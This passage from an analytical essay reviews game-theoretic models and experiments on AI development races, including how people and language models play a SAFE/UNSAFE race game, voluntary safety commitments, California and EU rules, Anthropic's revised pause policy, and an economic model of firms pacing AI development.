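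More cooperation didn't always mean a higher total payoff. Peer punishment increased cooperation most, but it lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the target. A peer reward raises the total if the recipient gains more than the giver spends. Nguyen and colleagues found that payments to players who punish or reward others raised the total even after they subtracted the institution's spending.

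The game does not model an AI race, and it assumes that its institution always has money and is always willing to act. It therefore gives some guidance on how to spend an enforcement budget, but none on how to persuade governments or companies to provide one.

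## 2026: how people and language models play the race

In the race models, developers' behaviour follows from payoffs and an assumed rule of imitation. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published the first behavioural test of the race game with human players. The players chose UNSAFE in more than half of their decisions at every level of risk, and their rival's last move predicted their choices better than the risk did. A month later, Han and different co-authors published a study of language models playing the same game.

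### The experiment

Software paired online volunteers, who each ran one of two rival companies. In every round, each player chose either SAFE, which moved them one step, or UNSAFE, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each round's payoffs were the same as in the baseline example. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

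The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, which was fixed for each pair. The loser did not face this risk, however often it had played UNSAFE.

Going faster cannot end this race sooner, so the three zones begin at different levels of risk than in the baseline model. Two players who are always SAFE earn 59 each on average, and two who are always UNSAFE earn 68 × (1 − risk). SAFE is therefore better for the pair when the risk is above about 13%. If these are the only two strategies, the payoffs make SAFE risk-dominant above about 66%, which puts one of the tested risks in each zone:

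| Maximum risk | Both SAFE | Both UNSAFE | UNSAFE against SAFE | Zone | UNSAFE choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | innovation | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | dilemma | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | compliance | 56% |

The last column covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round on. If people's behaviour had matched the zones, nearly all of these decisions would have been UNSAFE at 60% and SAFE at 90%.

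### Risk made little difference

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected less UNSAFE play at 90% than at 60%, and they expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they played UNSAFE. The data supported neither prediction. The reported effect sizes imply that the true difference in UNSAFE play between 60% and 90% is unlikely to exceed about seven percentage points in either direction. At 90%, a winner who played UNSAFE as often as the average player had about an even chance of losing everything.

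In a simple comparison, UNSAFE play was significantly more common in the 10% group, but this is weaker evidence. The researchers added this group after seeing how people behaved in the first two. South Africans made up 69% of it, but only 23% of the 60% group. The difference is not significant in the regressions, which account for nationality, age and sex.

Risk may have mattered so little because a player can gain a small lead with little chance of a setback. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays SAFE. A player who opens UNSAFE and then plays SAFE for eight rounds wins by half a step, with a 10% chance of a setback. That is worth about 99, compared with 59 for always playing SAFE. This explains why a player might play UNSAFE once or twice, but not why people did so more than half the time.

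People do respond to risk in some games where they share the danger. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, a study of collective-risk games, notes that a high probability of loss generally leads people to contribute more to preventing it. But in the original collective-risk game, described in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, only about half of the groups averted a catastrophe that was otherwise 90% likely. Risk may have influenced these players more because they had a common target and no rival to beat.

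### Following a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people tended to play UNSAFE after their rival had done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for the rival having just played UNSAFE is 0.607 (p = 0.002). For someone who has just played SAFE and would otherwise have a 50% chance of playing UNSAFE, this corresponds to a chance of about 65% if the rival's last move was UNSAFE.

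The effect is smaller and less certain in the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of UNSAFE play. The coefficient falls to 0.282, with p = 0.057. Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect differences between pairs. However, the planned regression could also understate any real influence between players, because players who copy each other end up at a similar level.

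The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, is even weaker. When both players had just chosen SAFE, the one further behind was more likely to switch to UNSAFE (p = 0.048), but this result is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen UNSAFE, the estimates suggest instead that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

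Playing UNSAFE puts people ahead, so the leaders include many who were inclined to play UNSAFE anyway. Pham and colleagues raise this problem for their language models, and it applies equally to people. The rules also give a trailing player a good reason other than fear to play UNSAFE. It always pays 1.4 more per round, and a player who can no longer catch up will never face the setback, whereas a real company that is behind can still cause a disaster.

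In a two-round experiment by Necker, which used a different kind of contest, losing the first round led people to cheat more in the second, while winners tended to cheat less. This gives some support to the idea that losing encourages people to cut corners. The idea seems reasonable, but the race experiment adds little evidence for it.

People who chose UNSAFE on their first move were also more likely to choose it later, though this effect is only marginally significant in the fullest regression. Together, all these factors explain little of the variation in what people did.

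### Fitting four strategies to the data

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always SAFE, always UNSAFE, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with SAFE and the other with UNSAFE. Always SAFE is never an equilibrium, because the copier that starts with UNSAFE can use its half-step lead to win the prize.

At 90%, the only equilibrium is the copier that opens SAFE. Against an always-UNSAFE rival, it stays half a step behind and loses, but it earns about 16.6. If it had opened UNSAFE, it would have tied and earned about 6.8. Losing earns more than tying because only winners can have a setback in this game.

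Pham and colleagues report from their reconstruction that, with fairly strong selection (β = 2), the model predicts UNSAFE play rates of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three levels of risk. People's rates were 64%, 56% and 56%. To match these rates more closely, Fernández Domingos and Han reduced β to 0.01 and raised the mutation rate to 5%, so that payoffs had much less influence and players often tried strategies at random.

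The better fit is not strong evidence for the model. Adding enough noise to almost any version would bring it near the human results, because an equal mix of the four strategies produces exactly 50% UNSAFE play at any risk. The experiment also did not test imitation, because each person ran one race against one rival and never saw which strategies earned most in the wider population.

### What this means for interventions

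In the early models, copying a rival played little part in short races because it brought little benefit. If people respond to their rivals anyway, preventing the first UNSAFE move could matter more than those models imply, since one UNSAFE move may provoke another. Players in the experiment saw their rival's choice after every round. AI companies usually know much less about each other's precautions, and may react to rumours or to a rival's speed instead.

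The results also give some reason to doubt policies that work only by making a disaster worse for the developer. People could respond quite differently to the sanctions in the earlier models, because those slow a violator immediately, while a setback at the end of the race is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han tested no sanctions, rewards or commitments, but they list monitoring, liability and commitments among the extensions to try next.

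Until someone runs those experiments, the nearest evidence comes from other games. Few of these games involve a race or a prize for finishing first, so they are better evidence about how people treat agreements and penalties than about how large the effect would be in an AI race.

### Agreements that people write themselves

In Han's commitment model, signatories must promise to play SAFE in every round. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025), 371 participants in groups of three chose their own promises. Each person earned more by producing more, but the group's total production raised the risk that each of them would lose that round's earnings. The group did best if each member produced 19.2 units, but self-interested members would each produce 25.8.

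In some groups, members proposed limits for themselves, voted on them and then decided individually whether to join the agreement. In others, those who joined also paid an automatic penalty for every unit above their limit. The results without peer evaluation were:

| | No agreement | Pledges | Pledges with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | – | 85% | 80% |
| Kept their pledge | – | 90% | 98% |
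| Pledged less than they had produced before | – | 33% | 19% |
| Average production | 23.5 | 23.6 | 24.0 |

Most people joined and kept their promises, but they had promised so little that production did not fall. High compliance is therefore a poor measure of success when participants write their own commitments. Similarly, an AI company could commit only to tests it already runs.

A second feature of Han's model, that the agreement takes effect only if everyone signs, does better in laboratory experiments. In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013), members paid a deposit and got it back if they contributed as promised. Groups achieved nearly the best possible result when every player had to join, but the agreement worked far less well, and sometimes did harm, when it required only some of them.

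An earlier working paper by McEvoy (2008) found a similar pattern when members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves. Contributions were lower overall under these conditions, but rose significantly when an agreement needed everyone to join. These results favour the all-or-nothing rule, at least in small groups. They don't show whether a company would drop its precautions if a rival refused to sign.

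Promises can also be effective without penalties, though the evidence is mixed. *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money* cites several experiments in which promises and verbal agreements increased cooperation. Del Ponte and colleagues review others in which formal non-binding pledges made no difference. They note that free conversation seems to help more, so a pledge's effect may depend on the discussion around it.

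### Penalties, rewards and paid enforcers

Contests with cheating are more like a race, because a cheat can take the prize from an honest rival. Wu and Bayer (2025), in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, studied contestants whose coach or manager also gains from a win. Holding both liable reduced cheating when fines were high. Their theory predicted that joint liability would increase cheating when fines were low, but this did not happen in the experiment. For AI companies, the comparison suggests penalizing the managers who set deadlines as well as the engineers who skip tests.

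Late detection can make a slowdown useless in the race model, and it is also a problem in sport. *Conditional pension funds to combat cheating in sporting contests* proposes that athletes pay part of their earnings into a fund and get the money back long after their careers end, if nobody has caught them doping by then. In laboratory tests, the scheme compared favourably with fines and bans. A developer's deposit could similarly remain at risk after the race ends, but it would have to be very large to matter beside the prize.

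Han and colleagues found that punishment usually did at least as well as reward in the dilemma zone. People seem to respond to both about equally in simple games. *Punishing defectors and rewarding cooperators* (2020) tested both with 526 participants in a prisoner's dilemma. Each increased cooperation, and the difference between them was not significant. The game had only one round, so it cannot show whether rewarders would die out as they do in the race model.

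Paying enforcers may be riskier than the models imply. In the evolutionary models of Nguyen and colleagues, payments to punishers increased cooperation the most, but those punishers only targeted defectors. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes an experiment with 950 people in which a punisher could take money from someone whether or not that person had shared fairly. Cooperation suffered when punishers profited. People have less reason to behave well if they expect a paid enforcer to punish them anyway.

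*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* offers a human parallel to over-regulation. In its experiments, people played a game where contributing to the group was inefficient, and peer punishment still helped enforce contributions. So the worry that sanctions can entrench the wrong behaviour does not depend on the race model's payoffs.

When individual violations are hard to see, punishing the whole group may help. In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023), players knew the group's total contribution but saw only unreliable signals of what each member had contributed. Groups cooperated more when they could commit in advance to collective punishment for missing a target than when punishment fell on individuals. An AI agreement would need an equally clear total, and safety work has no obvious one.

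### Language models as users, developers and regulators

Language models are cheaper to use as players than people are. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had them play the users, developers and regulators in the earlier game. In each game, the same model played all three roles, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral.

Conditional trust, under which users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation, had opposite effects with the two language models. In one-round games, it made the users played by GPT-4o more trusting and the developers and regulators more compliant. With Mistral Large, it led mostly to distrust, unsafe development and no enforcement, even when enforcement reduced the regulator's payoff only slightly. The evolutionary model had predicted safe development and wide adoption in that case.

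The results changed again when the game was repeated. Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o began cooperatively but cooperated less over time, while Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered. A researcher using only one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about a policy. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that real-world attitudes in the training data influenced the models' choices. They report no test of whether the models understood the game.

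### Language models in the race

Pham and colleagues made such a test central to their August 2026 study. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, 685 questions about the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of a race only 37% of the time, updated that state after a move 22% of the time, and calculated an expected payoff 17% of the time.

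This warning is useful because a model can give a sensible-looking answer every round without knowing who is ahead. However, the seven models that Pham and colleagues compared with people did not take the test, so nobody knows how well they understood the race. The paper's title calls the models "frontier", but five of the seven are small and low-cost.

Over the first five rounds, people played UNSAFE 56% of the time. The figure was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Pham and colleagues also give figures by risk for five of the models. People's figures leave out the first round:

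| UNSAFE play at a maximum risk of | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models and Claude Opus 5 responded to risk more than people did. Opus 5 chose UNSAFE in nearly every decision at low risk and in almost none at high risk. Each model raced a copy of itself, and this pattern also gives the highest payoff if both copies do the same thing. It is impossible to tell from Opus 5's moves whether it worked that out or simply reacted to the stated risk.

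People's play varied much more than any one model's. When Pham and colleagues sorted 760 sequences of play into eleven common patterns, the human sequences covered all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but more than half of its sequences fitted none of the patterns, so a similar average does not show that a model plays like a person.

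The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players was a better predictor. The human pattern was weak, though, since a statistical model using five such predictors did only slightly better than guessing.

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in groups of three to five. GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rates were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model shows the steady rise with group size that the evolutionary formula might lead one to expect, but there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and no matching two-player races.

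### How much the wording mattered

The description of the company's executive in the language models' prompts had a far larger effect than the number of players. Changing it from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking increased UNSAFE play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. The two results are not really comparable, because a description in a prompt works more like an instruction than a personality.

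In tests with Qwen, Pham and colleagues replaced the words SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q and set the same race in different stories. Several stories changed how the model played when P meant SAFE, but none did when Q meant SAFE. Qwen had also failed a comprehension test for this version, so the result shows that its choices were unstable, not that it had reasoned about the stories.

Simulated players can still help researchers find confusing instructions and try out many designs before paying people to take part. But they cannot replace people, let alone companies with boards, investors and reputations. For instance, a sanction tested on GPT-5-nano might look successful only because that model was rarely UNSAFE even without the sanction.

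The language models' behaviour matters more directly if companies or regulators let AI agents make some of these decisions. One sentence about an executive's appetite for risk can turn a mostly SAFE player into a mostly UNSAFE one, which would be a serious problem in that case. A regulator would need to check the instructions as well as the model, and repeat the check whenever either changed.

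## 2017–2026: how the results reached policy, and what commitments were tried

Han and colleagues built their models to advise regulators, but there is little documented evidence that regulators have used them. The clearest evidence is a few citations in an international report on AI safety, which support one of the models' assumptions rather than a result. Governments and AI companies have tried their own commitments, but none works quite like the agreement in the race model.

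### A workshop, a grant and an article

People were discussing AI races at workshops before Han's group began to model them. In October 2017, the AI company GoodAI and the AI Roadmap Institute held a meeting in Tokyo on how to stop a race from undermining safety. The write-up by Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership lists 14 participants, none from Han's group.

Some of the participants' questions resemble those studied with the later commitment model. They asked why a developer would join an alliance and stay in it, what would make the winner of a race keep earlier promises, and how anyone could guarantee safety if some developers refused to cooperate. They also worried that regulation could go too far. If companies found the rules unacceptable, they might break them and risk the penalty, much as banning alcohol or gambling pushes it into illegal markets.

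*Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier workshop on the same problem, held in Tokyo. The workshop helped prepare a public competition for solutions, which drew 59 entries and paid out $15,000, according to GoodAI's *15000 of prizes for solving the AI race finalists*. Han's group cites *Avoiding the Precipice* in its race papers, so in this case the workshop influenced the models rather than the reverse.

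Han then won a $224,747 grant, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023). The grant ran from November 2018 to July 2021 and covered the research agenda that Han and colleagues presented in Honolulu. The proposal's aim was to find incentives for safety "without undue restrictions that would slow down development", so avoiding over-regulation was a goal of the project from the start. This may help explain why the group measured success by developers' payoffs, though it doesn't make the later finding about over-regulation wrong. Another aim, listed in NOVA LINCS's *Incentives for safety agreement compliance in AI race*, was to give policymakers suggestions for regulating the race.

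In March 2021, the group published its suggestions in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. The article divides AI races into short "sprints" and long "marathons". It argues that regulators should deal with sprints first, because developers who ignore safety always win them. Regulating marathons is less urgent and could stifle useful innovation. The article therefore recommends finding out how long each race will last.

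The article does not mention that, even in a short race, regulation is needed in the model only in the dilemma zone, where the risk is intermediate. Han does mention the level of risk in *The Anh Han*, a profile on the website of the funder, the Future of Life Institute.

The sporting terms are also misleading, because a race with a large enough prize counts as short in the model, however many years it takes. Most readers would call a 30-year race to build a general AI a marathon, so a regulator who relied on the article might not regulate it.

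### What the safety reports took from the models

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which independent experts wrote with the backing of about 30 countries, cites two papers from this line of research: a 2019 paper by Han and colleagues and the study of races on networks. It cites them for the concern that companies in a winner-takes-all market may develop AI as fast as possible and spend too little on safety. It also notes a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

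The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the same two papers and the 2020 baseline model, this time for the point that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster ones. A company that delays a model for more testing may also lose market share.

The race models assume that careful companies lose ground, so they can show the consequences of that assumption but not whether it is true. Neither passage uses the results on sanctions, rewards, commitments or over-regulation, which is little uptake for seven years of work.

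Some similarities between the race papers and later policy may not be the result of influence. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may do harm and waiting may leave society exposed. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma in the race papers, but the 2026 report cites other sources for it. California and the European Union can now penalise companies that break safety promises. This matches the recommendation drawn from the commitment model, but there is no documented link between the model and their rules.

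### Real promises beside the modelled one

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the first prominent real-world commitments, a set of eight promises to the White House. They agreed, for example, to test their models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine more companies joined later. These commitments were much looser than the agreement in the race model, which binds a developer only if its rival signs too and slows down anyone who breaks it. No company made its promises conditional on what rivals did, and the White House agreement had no penalty of its own.

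At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting its own threshold for intolerable risk. Each also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that threshold.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the first set of promises by scoring 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half, and the average for protecting model weights was 17%. A company may do more than it discloses, especially about security, so a low score doesn't prove a breach. It does mean that outsiders can't tell an honest company that discloses little from a false committer.

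By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had published frameworks, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Publishing a framework is much easier than following it when it requires a delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long term. It also found no established way to check, before a model is released, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

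Two newer measures add penalties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also requires companies to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns.

The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Meta declined to sign but must still show in some other way that it complies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

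| | Conditional on rivals? | Can others see a breach? | Penalty | Developers who don't sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race model | yes | always, after one round | slowdown | free |
| White House, 2023 | no | only what companies disclose | none of its own | free |
| Seoul, 2024 | no | only what companies disclose | none of its own | free |
| California, SB 53 | no | partly, through incident reports and employees | up to $1 million per violation | bound by law if large enough |
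| EU code and AI Act | no | partly, through the Commission's evaluations | fines and limits on market access | still bound by the Act |

The White House and Seoul commitments resemble the version of the model with no slowdown, in which a developer that breaks its commitment goes unpunished. Reputation could still restrain a real company, but only if people find out about the breach.

The fines are small compared with the prize for winning the race. SB 53's framework rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's fine of up to 3% of turnover is much larger, but it is doubtful that it would change a short race, since even losing all ordinary income hardly does so in the baseline model. The Commission's power to restrict market access is more promising because it acts more like a slowdown. However, that power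 is only four months old, and the Commission would have to use it early enough to affect who wins.

A law that penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks may also discourage them from writing strict ones. People in Del Ponte and colleagues' climate experiment likewise tended to make weak promises and keep them. SB 53 does not stop a company from weakening its framework, but if the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons.

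California and the EU bind even developers who would rather not sign, which avoids the problem of a single holdout profiting from everyone else's restraint. Developers also lose the freedom to refuse, which prevented over-regulation in the model, but that loss matters less for AI that could harm many outsiders.

### Anthropic drops a promise, then asks everyone to slow down

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. The company argued in its revised policy that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. *TIME* reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was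 leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The race model partly supports this argument, because its successful committers are SAFE only towards others who have signed. But conditional restraint needs an agreement that rivals can join. Without one, a committer behaves exactly like a developer that never intended to be SAFE. The new promise is also hard for outsiders to check, because the company itself judges whether it is ahead and how large the risk is.

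In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision as evidence. The Next Web reported that the signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026).

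Between these two events, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that safety research and institutions need time to catch up with what AI can do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that the heads of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon expressed support. In a statement dated July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had already urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

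Opponents of pacing have two main objections. One is that if a company slows down, a rival will press ahead, which is also the reason Anthropic gave in February for not pausing alone. The other is that government intervention could mostly protect the leading companies and their profits.

In the second part of his essay, published in November, Amodei announced the training delay of at least six weeks. He also said that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Its main value would have to come from persuading others to slow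 down too.

### When rivals might slow down without a government

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would do that without a government forcing them to. Fudenberg had worked with Imhof on the mathematics behind the race models' time shares, but this model does not use imitation. Its two firms plan ahead and play a continuous version of a repeated game, in which each can respond to the other's past actions.

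Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). The level of capability that researchers know how to make safe rises at a fixed speed g, where 0 < g < 1. Whenever the leader is above that level, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. Firms discount future profits at a rate r.

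Suppose both firms start exactly at the safe level. They can *race* at full speed, or they can *pace*, which means advancing at speed g and never going above it. In the simplest case, the danger is a constant λ per year whenever the leader is above the safe level. For each unit of current profit, the two choices are then worth

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth more if

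λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth in profit that both firms give up by slowing down together. It is fairly small because each firm loses some of its own progress but is harmed less by its rival's progress.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival keeps growing. It also makes the world no safer unless it is the leader, since the danger depends on whoever is ahead. Even a leader gains from slowing alone only if

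λ > (1 − g)α.

The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from the paper. Suppose a firm's progress at full speed adds 30% a year to its profit, its rival's progress at full speed reduces that profit by 20% a year, the safe level rises at half of full speed, and firms discount the future at 15% a year. The two thresholds are then 5% and 15%. The table gives values in years of current profit.

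| Yearly danger while racing | Both race | Both pace | Which can be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | racing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | racing or pacing |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | pacing |

At 3%, the firms are better off racing, so no agreement between them would make them pace. At 20%, a leader slows down even if its rival doesn't. At 10%, each firm would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of the paper's examples from this middle range, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 by continuing to race and 0.3396 by slowing down until its rival catches up and then racing again.

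Anthropic's argument in February and Amodei's in September are both correct in the middle range, where slowing down alone fails but slowing down together is better for everyone in the industry. Each firm's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, so a leading company that drops its promise could do harm even if keeping it alone would have put the company at too great a disadvantage.

If the danger grows as the leader moves further above the safe level, the same thresholds apply to an *effective hazard*, the constant danger under which racing would be worth the same to the firms.

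### Why the answer differs from the race model

In the evolutionary race, developers in the dilemma zone become UNSAFE unless someone changes the payoffs. Here, restraint can survive without a contract, a fine or an outside body. The threat of racing deters firms as a penalty would, because if one firm breaks away, its rival immediately starts racing too.

This makes the game much like the race model with commitments. At a danger of 10%, two pacing firms each get 10. If either races, the other responds at once and both get 6.7. Three of the four payoffs are the same, as they were for committers and open non-committers, so pacing is risk-dominant whenever two pacing firms get more than two racing firms. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, even firms that only imitated each other would tend towards pacing when the danger is above the 5% threshold.

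The threat is also more believable than the one in the race model, because each firm has only one speed and one rival to watch.

### Hidden progress and late pauses

Quick responses require firms to see each other's progress, but AI companies often have unreleased models. The paper therefore adds a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly races can build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

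In the example above, the paper's formula implies that pacing can remain an equilibrium with a delay of up to about a year when the danger is 6%, and nearly six years when it is 10%. But imitation may not favour that equilibrium, because a firm that paces does badly while its rival secretly races during the delay. Pacing is risk-dominant only for delays of up to about five months at 6% and two and a half years at 10%. If profits, dangers and discounting all ran ten times as fast, the five-month limit would fall to about two weeks.

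The paper suggests that an outside evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by following a company's internal research and reporting on it, so that a rival would learn about a burst of progress before the product came out. In the middle range of danger, this could be enough to sustain pacing without any fine. Below the lower threshold it would achieve nothing, because the firms would rather race even if they could see all of each other's progress.

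A pause can also come too late. Once both firms are above the safe level, they remain in danger while they wait for safety research to catch up, and they give up growth. In the example, evenly matched firms would rather keep racing than wait more than about 3.2 years if the danger is 10%, or about 11 months if it is 6%. A firm with a clear lead is even less willing to wait because it would also lose its lead.

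This is a problem for Amodei's proposal, which assumes that AI is already moving too fast for safety research. Agreement is easiest to reach before the gap opens. Faster safety research would help by shortening the wait and lowering both thresholds. If the safe level in the example rose at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the thresholds would fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. But the model fixes the speed of safety research, so the firms in it can't change it.

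### Cooperation that suits the firms

The thresholds show how much danger the firms will accept for profit. A disaster in the model costs them only their future profits, and the paper notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to society. Suppose the harm to outsiders is nine times the firms' loss. If we ignore any benefits to outsiders, pacing in the example is then better for society when the danger is above 0.5% a year, but the firms will not pace until it reaches 5%. Voluntary commitments in the race model leave the same gap between what is better for society and what the firms choose.

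Impatience widens the gap. Gan divides a lab's reluctance to slow down into parts that come from discounting the future, ignoring the danger to others, and competing with other labs. An agreement between labs can address the competition and the danger they pose to each other, but it does not make them more patient.

Firms can also cooperate in ways that add to the danger. The paper shows that if two firms are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns at risky development, each holding back while the other moves ahead, and both get a higher payoff than they would from pacing. The example at 10% meets the conditions for this equilibrium. A government that saw two leading companies coordinate their speeds therefore could not assume that those speeds were safe.

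When the danger is below the lower threshold, steady pacing is impossible, but the paper proves that firms must also be very impatient for constant racing to be the only possible outcome. In the example, the discount rate and the yearly danger would have to add up to more than 130%.

The model's largest omission is probably other competitors. It has two firms and no newcomers, while at least five well-funded American laboratories are at or near the frontier, and China also has strong developers. A third firm could race while the first two paced, and the danger would then depend on the third. The first two could threaten to race in response, but that would punish each other as much as the newcomer. Pacing would also make the leaders more profitable, which would attract newcomers unless someone kept them out. An agreement among the leaders may not last without that protection, so critics who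 fear that pacing would protect the leading companies have a point.
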